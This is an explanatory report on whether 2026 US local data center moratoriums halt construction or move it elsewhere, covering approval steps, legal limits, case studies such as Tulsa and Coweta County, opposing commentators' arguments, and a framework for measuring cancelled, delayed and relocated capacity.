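# Do Local Data Center Moratoriums Halt Construction or Relocate It?

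## How data centers are approved and what a moratorium suspends

A data center is a building or campus of buildings full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Companies that train and run AI models need many of these computers, and their demand has set off a construction boom in the United States. People who live near the proposed sites often object to the noise, the water use and the possible effect on their electricity bills. In 2026, hundreds of towns, cities and counties responded with moratoriums, which temporarily suspend the approvals a new data center needs. Whether a moratorium stops construction, slows it or moves it elsewhere depends a good deal on which approvals it suspends and how many of them a project already has.

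### What a large data center is and who builds one

Builders measure a data center's size by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 MW. The research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW of computing power in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI separately estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including buildings, electrical equipment, labor and land.

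Most proposals are smaller than that. Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* says a development might need 100 to more than 500 MW. Project Sail, in Coweta County, Georgia, is at the upper end of what a county board is likely to see. It is a $17 billion project of about 900 MW, with nine buildings on more than 800 acres, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026).

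Hyperscalers and colocation developers build data centers. Hyperscalers run very large computing fleets of their own. The four biggest are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose combined capital spending reached $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Colocation developers put up the buildings and lease the space to others. Prologis, the warehouse landlord behind Project Sail, is a colocation developer. The project's $17 billion price probably leaves out most of the computers, which a tenant usually buys. At Epoch AI's rates, 900 MW of capacity would cost about $40 billion with the hardware and $13 billion without. The tenant may also run the computers for another company. Oracle, for example, is the tenant of Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a campus that Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress* links to demand from OpenAI.

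### The steps from land to power

Several bodies share responsibility for approving a data center. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) describes a process divided among local governments, state agencies and utilities, with many of their reviews running at the same time. The details differ by state, but the order of approvals is broadly the same.

The developer first secures land, usually with an option, a paid right to buy a parcel later at an agreed price. Sometimes a middleman does this. peterjwicks, who writes about data center development on Substack, describes brokers who option a promising parcel and then offer it to data center companies. Project Sail began with Atlas Development, a small Georgia firm that specializes in getting land rezoned. Prologis was set to buy the 831-acre site from Atlas by May 2025, nearly a year before the county voted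 on the rezoning (The Real Deal, 2025).

The developer also asks the local utility for power. The utility studies whether its lines, its substations and the available generation can handle the load, and what upgrades would cost. In Maryland, the regional grid operator, PJM, takes part in that study, and the developer makes financial commitments in a power agreement.

The next step is zoning, where most of the public fights happen. A zoning code divides a city or county into zones and lists what owners may build in each. If the code already allows a data center on the parcel, the use is "by right", and staff only check the plans against the written standards. Otherwise the elected council or county board has to rezone the land, or a zoning body has to grant a special-use permit (also called a conditional-use permit). These approvals are discretionary, meaning officials can refuse them, and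 they involve public hearings. Large campuses typically need a discretionary approval, according to DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026). In Montgomery County, Maryland, conditional uses go through public notice, hearings and a quasi-judicial review, in which a hearing office weighs the evidence much as a court would (Montgomery Planning, 2026).

After zoning, the developer submits plans showing the buildings, roads, drains and noise controls, and then applies for grading and building permits. State agencies review air and water permits at the same time. Backup generators often need an air permit, and in Utah some projects must first monitor the air at the site, which can add about a year. Once construction ends, inspectors clear the building for occupancy and the utility connects the site and turns on the power.

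Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart hosted by a Maryland industry group, gives durations in months for the local steps. The table combines these durations with the construction estimate from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Step | Who decides | About how long |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Landowner and developer | A private deal, no set time |
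| Power request | Utility and grid operator, sometimes the state utility commission | Depends on the local grid |
| Rezoning or special-use permit | Council or county board; zoning board or hearing office | 12–24 months |
| Preliminary plan, then site plan | Planning board and agency staff | 18–27 months together |
| Detailed engineering plans | Agency staff | 6–9 months |
| Grading and building permits | Local permitting officials | 3–5 months together |
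| Construction | Developer, under local inspection | Under two years for the largest AI sites |
| Energizing | Utility, after building and fire inspections | Depends on substation and line work |

In a slow case, a Maryland project that needed rezoning would spend 39 to 65 months on the local steps if none of them overlapped. In Tyrone, Georgia, where Microsoft plans a data center, site plan review typically takes 60 days or more, according to the Town of Tyrone's *Microsoft Data Center Project Information*. A one-year moratorium is therefore a modest addition to a five-year sequence, but a large one for a developer who could otherwise go from bare ground to operation in two years.

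### What counts as a moratorium

The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines a moratorium as a local government's temporary pause on issuing new development approvals, such as zoning or building permits. News coverage often conflates moratoriums with other measures.

Unlike a moratorium, a ban has no end date. In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center applications for one year. KCUR called this pause a ban in the headline of *Outrage over secretive Missouri data center pushes city to ban new applications* (2025). The council later voted for a ban with no end date, according to Great Rivers Habitat Alliance, which had campaigned for it.

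A denial covers one application at one site, and other developers can still apply. A size cap is a permanent rule that allows smaller facilities. Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and then prohibited those above 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Withdrawing a tax break raises a developer's costs but still allows it to build. The governors of Ohio and Illinois both paused data center incentives in 2026, Thomson Reuters reported, but this did not suspend any building approvals.

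### Which steps stop and which go on

A local moratorium suspends steps in the middle of the approval sequence. Oklahoma City's, adopted in April 2026, stopped the city from accepting or processing applications and from issuing rezonings and permits, according to the City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). St. Charles stopped only the acceptance of applications. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a much broader 100-day pause in June 2025. According to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, a legal guide for municipalities, it covered special-use permits, rezonings, land-disturbance and building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy, the last document a finished building needs.

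The first and last steps in the approval sequence usually continue during a moratorium. A city council has no say over a private land option, and it does not normally control the utility's study or the state's air permit. A developer who expects the moratorium to end can therefore hold the land and keep working on the power supply, though some developers will not think this is worth the money.

Operating data centers also continue to run, and most approved projects can proceed. Charlotte's moratorium does not affect approved projects or adopted rezonings. In Maryland, a bill before the Howard County Council barred new plan submissions but allowed changes to plans the county had already approved. Some governments also exempt applications filed before the pause. Oklahoma City approved a rezoning for a Beltline Energy project filed before its moratorium, then extended the moratorium through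 2027, according to KTOK's *OKC Extends Data Center Moratorium Through 2027* (2026).

The law of vested rights explains part of this restraint. A developer who holds a valid permit, or in many states one who has spent heavily in reliance on it, gains a right to finish under the old rules. States differ on when that right begins, and developers sue over it. In Chatham County, North Carolina, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after a county zoning permit confirmed that the use was allowed by right. It has asked a court to strike down the county's moratorium, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a review of such cases by the law firm WilmerHale.

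Whether a moratorium stops a project can therefore depend more on timing than on the project's merits. Coweta County rezoned the site of Project Peach, a $1 billion data center, in April 2025. On May 6, the county adopted a 180-day moratorium on rezonings and permits, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. The main project affected was Project Sail, which was still waiting for rezoning.

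### The legal basis

Local governments get their power over land use from their states, and their power to suspend approvals is more secure in some states than in others. Minnesota and New Hampshire expressly allow moratoriums, Minnesota for up to one year. Louisiana courts have found authority for them in the general police power, which is the authority to protect health, safety and welfare. But Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the power to enact zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it.

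Where local governments have the power to adopt a moratorium, Columbia Law School finds that the procedural requirements are similar. The government must show that it needs time to study a land use or rewrite its rules. It must also set a definite end date, define the scope without discrimination and name a valid public purpose. State statutes often cap moratoriums at one year, though actual terms vary widely, with 60 days in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and almost three years in Harvey County, Kansas. Emergency ordinances can face a stricter test. In California, a developer argues that Imperial County needed to show a "current and immediate threat" to adopt its pause, and that opposition from residents does not qualify.

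The federal Constitution also limits moratoriums. The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for property they take, and landowners have argued that a freeze on building takes the use of their land for as long as it lasts. In a 2002 case about development around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a moratorium during the preparation of a land-use plan is not automatically a taking, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Courts must instead weigh each case on factors including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, the character of the government's action and the length of the delay. The majority counted 32 months at Tahoe, while the dissenters counted nearly six years and would have required compensation, according to California Planning & Development Report.

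The ruling gives local governments considerable discretion but favors cautious use of it. Columbia Law School advises them to keep a pause short, apply it only to future projects, exempt existing applications and allow exceptions for hardship. Each of these steps lowers the risk of a successful lawsuit but also lets more of the projects already in the queue go ahead.

### Tulsa's ordinance, from draft to extension

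In Tulsa, Oklahoma, for example, the zoning code treated data centers as light industry, a category for uses with few or no effects beyond the site. Project Anthem, a $1 billion data center that Meta is developing on 340 acres in the east of the city, then drew a backlash from residents. Councilor Laura Bellis proposed a 365-day moratorium on accepting and processing applications for data centers and on issuing building permits for them. The wording quoted in OK Energy Today's *Tulsa city council asked to implement data center moratorium* (2026) applied to "Data Center use" without a size threshold and provided for an exception and an appeal process.

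The council cut the term to nine months and passed the ordinance unanimously. According to *Oklahoma Moratoria*, it took effect on March 25, 2026, and was to end on December 31, or sooner if the city adopted new zoning rules for data centers. The exemptions covered the first two phases of Project Anthem, although the second still needed approvals. Morgan reported in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction* that Anthem was the only major data center project in the pipeline in Tulsa County at the time. The moratorium therefore let the project that had provoked it proceed. It restricted projects that developers might have proposed next, which are hard to count.

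The planning office used the time to draft rules. Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that by August the office had suggested three size classes, with data centers over 100,000 square feet confined to heavier industrial zones. It had also suggested a setback of 1,500 feet, instead of 250, from homes and other protected uses. Floor area is an imperfect basis for the classes because a small building packed with AI servers can use more electricity than a far larger warehouse. Bellis wanted the rules to account for water and power as well. Christian Bengel, the councilor for the Anthem district, had voted for the moratorium but doubted that the city could fairly single out one industry.

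The rules were not ready in time. In November, *Tulsa councilors likely to pass data center moratorium extension* (Potter, 2026) reported that the city was about to follow neighboring Broken Arrow, which had just extended its own moratorium. By early December, an extension through 2027 looked likely, and councilors expected to finish the rules by March 31 (Tomlinson, 2026, *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*).

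Montgomery County, Maryland, limited its moratorium to large data centers. The county executive had ordered a six-month pause in June 2026, and a developer, Atmosphere Data Centers, appealed, arguing that the executive had exceeded his authority. On July 28 the council passed its own 18-month moratorium, which defines a data center as a facility with a monthly electricity demand of at least 25 MW, The Banner reported.

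The council also changed the zoning code to prohibit building data centers of that size anywhere in the county until it decides where to allow them. *Data Center Legislation* (Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, 2026), the council members' memo proposing the change, called it a bridge to a full set of rules. But the prohibition does not expire with the moratorium. If the council has not agreed on new rules when the 18 months end in early 2028, large data centers will remain illegal in the county until it does.

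During its 180-day moratorium, which ran until December 2025, Coweta County wrote a new data center ordinance. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center* reported that officials then reviewed Project Sail under that ordinance. On April 7, 2026, commissioners voted 3-2 to rezone the land, on the condition that Prologis provide a plan for restoring the site if the campus is idle for more than a year.

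## What Bryce, Goreham and the construction press claimed

Coweta County's moratorium ended with an approval, and Tulsa's exempted the project that had provoked it. In October 2026, commentators who looked at the whole country drew opposite conclusions from hundreds of such cases. Robert Bryce, an energy writer who keeps a database of rejected projects, saw a profound shift in US politics. Steve Goreham, an energy author critical of climate policy, held that construction continues and moves to places that want the tax revenue. Because of a change in data source, the figures that Construction Dive (2026), a trade publication for builders, published in September 2026 support Goreham much less than they seem to.

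### Bryce's argument

In 16 years of reporting on land-use fights over energy projects, Bryce has documented nearly 1,200 rejections or restrictions of solar, wind and battery projects. In December 2025, *The Data Center Backlash Is Global* (Bryce, 2025) introduced a similar database for data centers, with more than two dozen US entries. Bryce opens with Indianapolis, where Google wanted the council to rezone 468 acres. Hundreds of people came to the meeting, enough to fill two overflow rooms, and Google withdrew the proposal minutes before a vote it was likely to lose.

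The list soon grew. By April 2026, as Bryce wrote in *AI Rejected* (2026), US communities had rejected or restricted more data centers since January 1 than in all of 2025. He had never seen anything like it in his years of covering wind and solar. His argument, put together from these posts and his October conclusion, runs as follows:

1. Opposition to data centers is widespread and growing fast.
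2. It draws on worries that many people share. Residents object to data centers for the same reasons they object to wind and solar farms, such as noise, spoiled views and lower property values. They also worry about electricity prices and water, distrust large technology companies and fear that AI will destroy jobs.
3. Because the worries are so varied, opponents come from across the political and demographic range.
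4. Much of what technology companies plan to build depends on communities' willingness to host it.
5. The backlash is therefore a lasting change in American politics, and more than a run of zoning disputes.

Opposition to data centers has grown. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. The tracker includes regulations as well as moratoriums, so fewer places than that have stopped taking applications.

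Bryce's count has a similar limit, because it combines rejections and restrictions. Bryce wrote that Tulsa's city council had voted to halt construction of new data centers for nine months, but the ordinance exempted Meta's Project Anthem. Tulsa's pause and Google's withdrawal from Indianapolis both belong on such a list, though only Indianapolis lost a project. The list shows how far resistance has spread, but it is a poor measure of how many megawatts that resistance has stopped.

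Other observers largely agree with Bryce about the causes of the backlash. Political scientists and organizers who follow it told Route Fifty, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (2026), that no single ideology drives it. They pointed to recurring local grievances, including electricity bills, water, noise, tax breaks and a fear that the industry will give little in return. Bryce also cited a study that found data centers warm the land around them by an average of 2°C. Hours after publishing, he found a critique by the writer Andy Masley that called the claim "wildly misleading", and he edited his description and linked to the critique. His argument does not depend on the heat claim, since people were already objecting on other grounds.

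The 2026 midterm campaigns support the claim that opposition crosses party lines. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor and a close ally of President Trump, ran ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent. This put Tiffany on the same side as Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who had run against Crowley in the primary, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wyoming, the Republican House candidate Chuck Gray called for a federal ban. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted state and federal moratoriums. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes similar unexpected alliances within communities.

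It is harder to judge whether those alliances will last. Two years earlier few people had heard of a data center, according to AP's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026), and the opposition has since brought Trump to the industry's defense. Republican voters may follow him, and the issue would then divide the parties as many others do. The experts Route Fifty quoted in June thought it too soon to call the anger a lasting break in partisan politics. Bryce had fewer doubts, and by early July he was calling the opposition "an unprecedented cultural backlash against Big Tech and AI" in *The AI Backlash Comes to Texas*, where he noted that three Florida counties had adopted moratoriums on a single day. He is probably right that the opposition is broad, but its permanence is a forecast based on about one election cycle of evidence.

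### Goreham's argument

Goreham's case starts from the companies that want to build. Watts Up With That?'s *Data Centers Soar Despite Opposition* (2026), which the climate-skeptic site posted on October 30 under the byline "Guest Blogger", reaches the same conclusion: the build-out "does not show signs of slowing down". In steps, the argument is:

1. Demand for AI computing keeps growing whatever individual towns decide.
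2. Developers can build a data center in many places, so a refusal at one site sends them to another.
3. Some towns need the revenue and will accept the project.
4. A place that bans data centers misses out on construction jobs, tax revenue and growth.
5. Total construction therefore continues.

Few people dispute the claim about demand. J.P. Morgan estimates that the large hyperscalers will spend $697 billion on data centers in 2026, according to Construction Dive, which is well above what Bryce had expected for the year. A town that turns away a data center also loses jobs and tax revenue, but this isn't evidence that projects move, because the town loses the revenue whether the developer builds in the next county or gives up.

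The argument depends mainly on how easily one site can replace another. Michael Beadle, of the Minneapolis builder Ryan Companies, told Construction Dive that he wanted a large and reliable supply of power, room to expand, a workable way to cool the computers and a favorable regulatory environment. He said that getting the power takes "strategic and lengthy relationships with utility partners". A developer that loses a site can apply for rezoning elsewhere within weeks but may have to restart its power request with a different utility.

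Size makes the search harder. David Guarino of the real estate research firm Green Street told the publication in April that a 100 MW data center would have been among the largest on the market a couple of years ago, and that projects above 1,000 MW now set the benchmark. Many towns have an industrial parcel and a substation that could serve a 100 MW data center, but far fewer could serve one above 1,000 MW. Computers that train AI models do not have to be near the models' users, however, so the developer of a very large campus can at least search the whole country. Goreham's assumption is still safer for projects of ordinary size than for the campuses that matter most to AI companies.

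Eastern Oregon supports Goreham's claim that some places will accept data centers. Amazon began building in Morrow and Umatilla counties about 15 years ago and has made the area one of the state's biggest hubs. On September 8, 2026, Governor Tina Kotek endorsed a statewide moratorium and paused new developments on state-owned land. Local officials did not expect her to slow the expansion, according to OPB's *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026). But these counties had data centers long before the backlash, so Amazon's growth there is evidence that building continues in places that already have them. Goreham's argument also requires that projects refused by other towns be built elsewhere.

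The industry itself makes a version of the relocation claim. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said that a statewide moratorium would cause a state to give up investment, jobs and tax revenue "to nearby areas", according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Diorio has an obvious reason to give legislators this warning. But if his members could easily move their projects, they would have less reason to fight a moratorium. Their opposition suggests that moving would at least delay their projects.

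### What Construction Dive counted

Construction Dive used data from Cleanview, a market intelligence company that finds projects through state environmental permits, company websites, investor presentations, securities filings and local news. Cleanview updates their status with satellite analysis and press releases. In its data, the number of planned US projects rose by 203% and the number of operating ones by 124% between March 16 and August 24, 2026, a year in which local governments passed hundreds of measures against them. Virginia had the most planned projects, and Texas, Georgia, Ohio and Indiana also had many.

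However, the March and August figures came from different sources. Cleanview gave Construction Dive data on individual projects for March, while the reporters took the August numbers from Cleanview's public website, which may include projects that the March file left out. The March file also contained 37 projects due to open in 2025 whose current status was unknown. Construction Dive disclosed all this in its methods note and said it could not confirm how the August data classified those projects.

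The 124% increase in operating data centers is a reason to think the change of source mattered a great deal. An increase that large would require more data centers to have opened between March and August than were running in March, after decades of openings in the United States. Nobody could have ordered and built them in that time. Brennan Church, of the Miami developer Hut 8, told the same publication that the slowest electrical equipment often takes 40 to 60 weeks or more to arrive. Probably the August source lists more buildings. The March file may instead have covered only a recent part of the industry, in which case the percentage describes that part, not the whole country.

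A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose that no data centers opened between the two dates and that the new source inflated both counts by the same factor. The operating count rose 124%, so that factor would be 2.24. The planned count rose 203%, to 3.03 times its earlier level. Dividing 3.03 by 2.24 gives about 1.35, so planned projects would really have grown by about 35% in five months rather than tripled. The assumptions are crude, and the true figure could be well above or below 35%.

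Even a complete count of planned projects would be poor evidence for relocation. Planning a data center costs little compared with building one, so a developer who expects resistance may pursue several sites in the hope that one is approved. A developer who loses a site and applies at another can also be counted twice until the tracker removes the old listing. In both cases, local opposition would raise the number of planned projects without adding any capacity.

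SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a site-by-site model of the industry, responded to reports that half of the US data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. The firm reviews every site dozens of times a year. Over six months, it had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America, and by under 5% for colocation. Its analysts had been the first to point out some well-known delays, so they do not seem prone to overlooking them.

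This is better evidence that construction was continuing on schedule than the Cleanview comparison is. It has little bearing on the 2026 moratoriums, because a large building due to open by December 2026 would generally have been zoned before most of the moratoriums began. Projects still waiting for rezoning in 2026 would mostly have opened in 2028 or later, so neither a flat forecast for 2026 nor a busy construction season yet shows what happened to them.

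### Where the two arguments conflict

In November, RealClearPolitics linked to a video with Bryce under the title *Data Center Backlash and a Continued Expansion*. A backlash and an expansion can happen at the same time. Bryce's thesis is about what voters want and what officials will approve, while Goreham's is about the total amount of construction. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, reported in July that both were rising, although he doubted that they could keep rising together.

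Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose developers opened 60 data centers last year and would open 100 this year if nobody objected. Local governments block 20 of them. Five of the 20 open on time at other sites, and the other 15 are never built. Developers therefore open 85 data centers this year, 42% more than last year. Goreham could correctly point to rapid growth and Bryce to 20 local victories, but the country would still have lost 15 data centers to opposition. A national total cannot show these 15 because it counts only the data centers that opened. Researchers would have to track each blocked project to find them.

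Bryce and Goreham mainly disagree about whether enough communities will accept data centers. Bryce holds that the industry's plans depend on communities' consent, and his database records places that were unwilling. Goreham's argument requires enough other places to take the projects these communities refuse. Bryce's experience with renewable energy gives him little support, because developers built far more wind and solar capacity during the years he collected nearly 1,200 rejections and restrictions than in any earlier period. Developers can build a great deal despite many rejections if they have other land to turn to. A 1,000 MW data center has fewer alternative sites than a solar farm, however, so the comparison may favor Goreham's argument too much.

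Bryce and Goreham also disagree, at least by implication, about whether money wins towns over. In Goreham's account, tax revenue persuades towns to accept a data center. Many of the opponents in Bryce's account don't believe the benefits outweigh the harms, and some object to the industry's tax breaks. If these opponents are typical, developers will have to offer more than they used to, or go where officials are willing to overrule residents. Coweta County's commissioners approved Project Sail by a single vote.

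A developer can wait out a nine-month pause or find another county. But if the change in politics lasts, as Bryce expects, officials in counties that now welcome data centers will face the same kind of pressure, and developers will have fewer sites to choose from after each election. Goreham's conclusion could then be correct for 2026 but no longer hold in 2029.

A chip shortage could also keep Goreham's conclusion true for a while, even if sites are hard to replace. In May, Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's saw semiconductor shortages as a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition. A company that cannot get enough chips to fill its existing buildings loses little computing capacity when it loses a site. The loss begins to matter when the company has chips but no building ready for them.

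## Cancelled, delayed, relocated or replaced

Bryce's list of refusals and Goreham's national totals both leave out what happened to a project after a town turned it away. In August 2026, the owner and developer of a site in Clayton County, Georgia, gave up a data center plan and decided to pursue housing there, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). That site will not have a data center, but someone may still build the same computing capacity elsewhere in the country.

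A blocked project is one that officials refuse or suspend, or that its developer withdraws, after a moratorium, a denial, a lawsuit or organized opposition. It can have four outcomes:

- Cancellation: nobody builds the project, and nothing takes its place.
- Delay: the capacity opens later than planned, at the same site or another.
- Relocation: the same developer builds the project at another site.
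- Replacement: a different project, often another company's, supplies the capacity instead.

Delay overlaps with relocation and replacement, because a developer who starts again elsewhere usually finishes late. A useful record of a blocked project therefore includes whether the capacity ever opened and, if so, how many months late.

### Hard cases

A project that moves even ten miles into the next county has relocated. AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same people's air and water.

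When a developer drops one site and builds on another, it can be hard to tell whether the second replaces the first. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that leading operators routinely hold land in several places. When a vote looks likely to go against them, developers increasingly withdraw, then move to a friendlier jurisdiction or refile a modified design. But a company may have planned to build on its second site anyway, a year or two later. In that case, it has used the second site early, and losing the first reduces what it builds only if it later runs short of land.

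If a developer cuts a 600 MW proposal to 400 MW to win approval, the 400 MW is delayed by the time the redesign and new hearings take, and the other 200 MW is cancelled unless someone builds it elsewhere. A project that shrinks therefore has two outcomes, so it is better to count megawatts than projects.

A project that returns after a moratorium ends has been delayed, sometimes only briefly. The board of Logan County, Illinois, adopted a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, but by early July the state's attorney had declared it invalid. *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026) reported that this put a $5 billion proposal from Hut 8 back on track for a possible vote in August. Hill County, Texas, had eight potential data centers when it adopted a one-year moratorium for its unincorporated areas in May, according to *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban* (Lee,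 2026). *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reported that the county replaced the moratorium in early June with a checklist of requirements for developers, after a lawsuit.

The delay to a project can be shorter or longer than the moratorium. A developer still waiting for a power connection may lose no time during a 12-month pause. But a project depends on coordinating land, power, equipment orders and customer commitments. Depp (2026) warns in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, an essay against moratoriums, that a delay to one of these can make the whole project fall through. In that case, a six-month pause would lead to a cancellation.

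The hardest case to classify is a project whose customer gives up waiting and leases space from a rival. Anthropic committed $45 billion over three years for access to SpaceX's 300 MW Colossus 1 data center, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Nothing suggests that a moratorium caused this deal, but it shows how a company can gain computing capacity without adding any to the national total, because Colossus 1 already existed. If a company leased such a building after losing a site of its own, it would have the capacity it needed, but the country would still lack the capacity that was blocked. The lease would count as replacement only if the building would otherwise have stood idle, or if the rival used the income to build another that it would not otherwise have built.

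### Counting at different levels

Suppose a county refuses a 500 MW project. The developer builds 400 MW of it in a neighboring county of the same state, and the unmet demand leads a company in another state to build 100 MW that it would not otherwise have built. The refusal has kept all 500 MW out of the first county and reduced the state's total by 100 MW, but it has only delayed construction for the country as a whole. The project was halted in the county, while most of its capacity was relocated within the state, so people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the refusal worked.

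In climate policy, activity that escapes a local rule by moving is called leakage. For example, if a country makes its cement plants pay for their carbon emissions, some production may shift to countries that don't. *Leakage effect*, an IPBES glossary entry taken from the UN's climate science panel, applies the term to increases outside a jurisdiction that offset part of a reduction inside it, at any level from a single project to a world region. Economists usually express leakage as a percentage, dividing the increase outside by the reduction inside. In the county example above, leakage is 100%. Without the 100 MW in the other state, it would be 80%.

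Leakage includes replacement by another company's project as well as relocation of the original one. A draft standard from the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, counts changes caused by shifts in market demand or supply as leakage. When a county refuses a data center, space becomes scarcer and rents rise, which may make another company's project outside the county worth building.

The comparison with climate policy is limited because some of a data center's harms are local. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so a rule with 100% leakage achieves nothing. Noise stays near the building, so a town that objects to noise achieves its goal even if the project is built 50 miles away. But AI Now Institute points out that a new data center can raise electricity bills for every customer in a utility's service region, and often across state lines. A town that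 sends a project to the next county may therefore still pay higher bills.

Capacity can move to even more places worldwide. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models data centers whose grid connections are late. In the model, investing only in the energy system leaves 10–15% of global capacity facing connection delays by 2030, but shifting computing between regions could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online by then. Requiring responses within 50 milliseconds instead of 100 increases the share still delayed by only about 3%. The model covers grid delays rather than moratoriums, and it shows what is technically possible under its assumptions, which set no explicit limit on fiber networks. It also treats a move from Europe to North Africa as a success, though a government that wants computing capacity inside its own borders would see that move as a loss.

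### The counterfactual problem

Measuring how much capacity a moratorium prevented requires knowing what developers would have built without it, which nobody can observe. Adding up the blocked proposals overstates the loss because developers propose far more data centers than they build.

Some proposals are duplicates. GlobeSt (2025) repeats a Financial Times comparison of developers who reserve power from several utilities to diners who book tables at several restaurants. A developer who loses one site may still build at another. Jason Carolan of the developer Flexential told Latitude Media that his company is often in talks with several power providers at once to see which request will succeed first. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told the same outlet that technology companies are sometimes offered the same project by several sellers and take a while to notice.

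Other proposals are speculative. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a company in Texas could join the queue for a grid connection by filling out an information form. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged that 311 GW of the more than 410 GW in that queue in April 2026 was phantom demand. Depp notes that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey asking for details of their plans.

The share of proposed projects that would have failed even without opposition is their attrition. Several estimates put it high:

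- The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit power to about 28% of the 1,066 GW that US data center developers have requested, according to Techstrong.it.
- Exelon, which owns utilities in the eastern United States, cut its data center queue by nearly 40% in July 2026, Techstrong.it also reports.
- Uptime Institute's *Many giant data center projects advance, despite risks* (2025) found that about as many projects above 100 MW had stalled or made little progress as had moved ahead quickly.

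None of these figures measures attrition among blocked projects. A request for power costs little, while a developer who reaches a zoning hearing has usually paid for a land option, engineers and lawyers, which suggests lower attrition than among power requests. On the other hand, Knuhtsen and colleagues say that opposition commonly stops speculative rezonings and rarely slows funded projects. Larger projects also tend to be less advanced. Connelly (2026) reports in *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines* that 53% of US projects had passed the permitting phases in the first quarter of 2026, but these made up only 32% of the capacity. An attrition rate of one half is reasonable for an example, but the true rate could be much higher or lower.

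Attrition among proposed data centers may also fall. Texas now requires developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and prove that they control their sites, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings have slowed. As fees like this remove the weakest proposals, more of the capacity that counties block will be capacity that would otherwise have been built.

The amount blocked is uncertain too. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion as "blocked or delayed" in a single quarter (*Q1 2026*, 2026). Its earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the proportions in 2026 were similar, most of the $130 billion would be in delayed projects. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, found 46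 projects that opposition had cancelled or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Only 15 had disclosed their capacity, which totaled about 8.2 GW.

Some moratoriums block no filed project. In Baltimore County, Maryland, no developer had formally applied before the pause began, according to The BayNet. As in Tulsa, the pause may still have deterred later applications, but a list of blocked projects cannot include applications that were never filed.

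### Adding up the loss

Cancellation and delay need a common unit before anyone can add them. A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity available for one year, so a 1 GW data center that opens two years late costs 2 gigawatt-years. The total loss over a period of H years is:

L = (1 − a) × B × [(1 − r) × H + r × d]

B is the blocked capacity in gigawatts and a is attrition, so B(1 − a) is the capacity that developers would otherwise have built. Of that capacity, r is the share that they relocate or others replace, and d is how many years late that share opens, up to a maximum of H. Projects that resume at their original site also count in r, since their capacity is only delayed. The remaining share, 1 − r, is missing for all H years.

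If B = 10 GW, a = 0.5, r = 0.8, d = 1.5 and H = 5, half of the 10 GW would have failed anyway, which leaves 5 GW. Of this, 1 GW is cancelled, removing 5 gigawatt-years over five years. The other 4 GW opens a year and a half late, removing another 6. The total loss is 11 gigawatt-years. Treating all 10 GW as lost for five years would give 50 gigawatt-years.

In this example, delay causes a larger loss than cancellation even though four-fifths of the real capacity survives. The table keeps B, a and H the same and varies the other two. Losses are in gigawatt-years, and the total for any case is the cancellation figure plus one of the delay figures.

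| r | Lost to cancellation | Lost to delay if d = 0.5 | Lost to delay if d = 1.5 | Lost to delay if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
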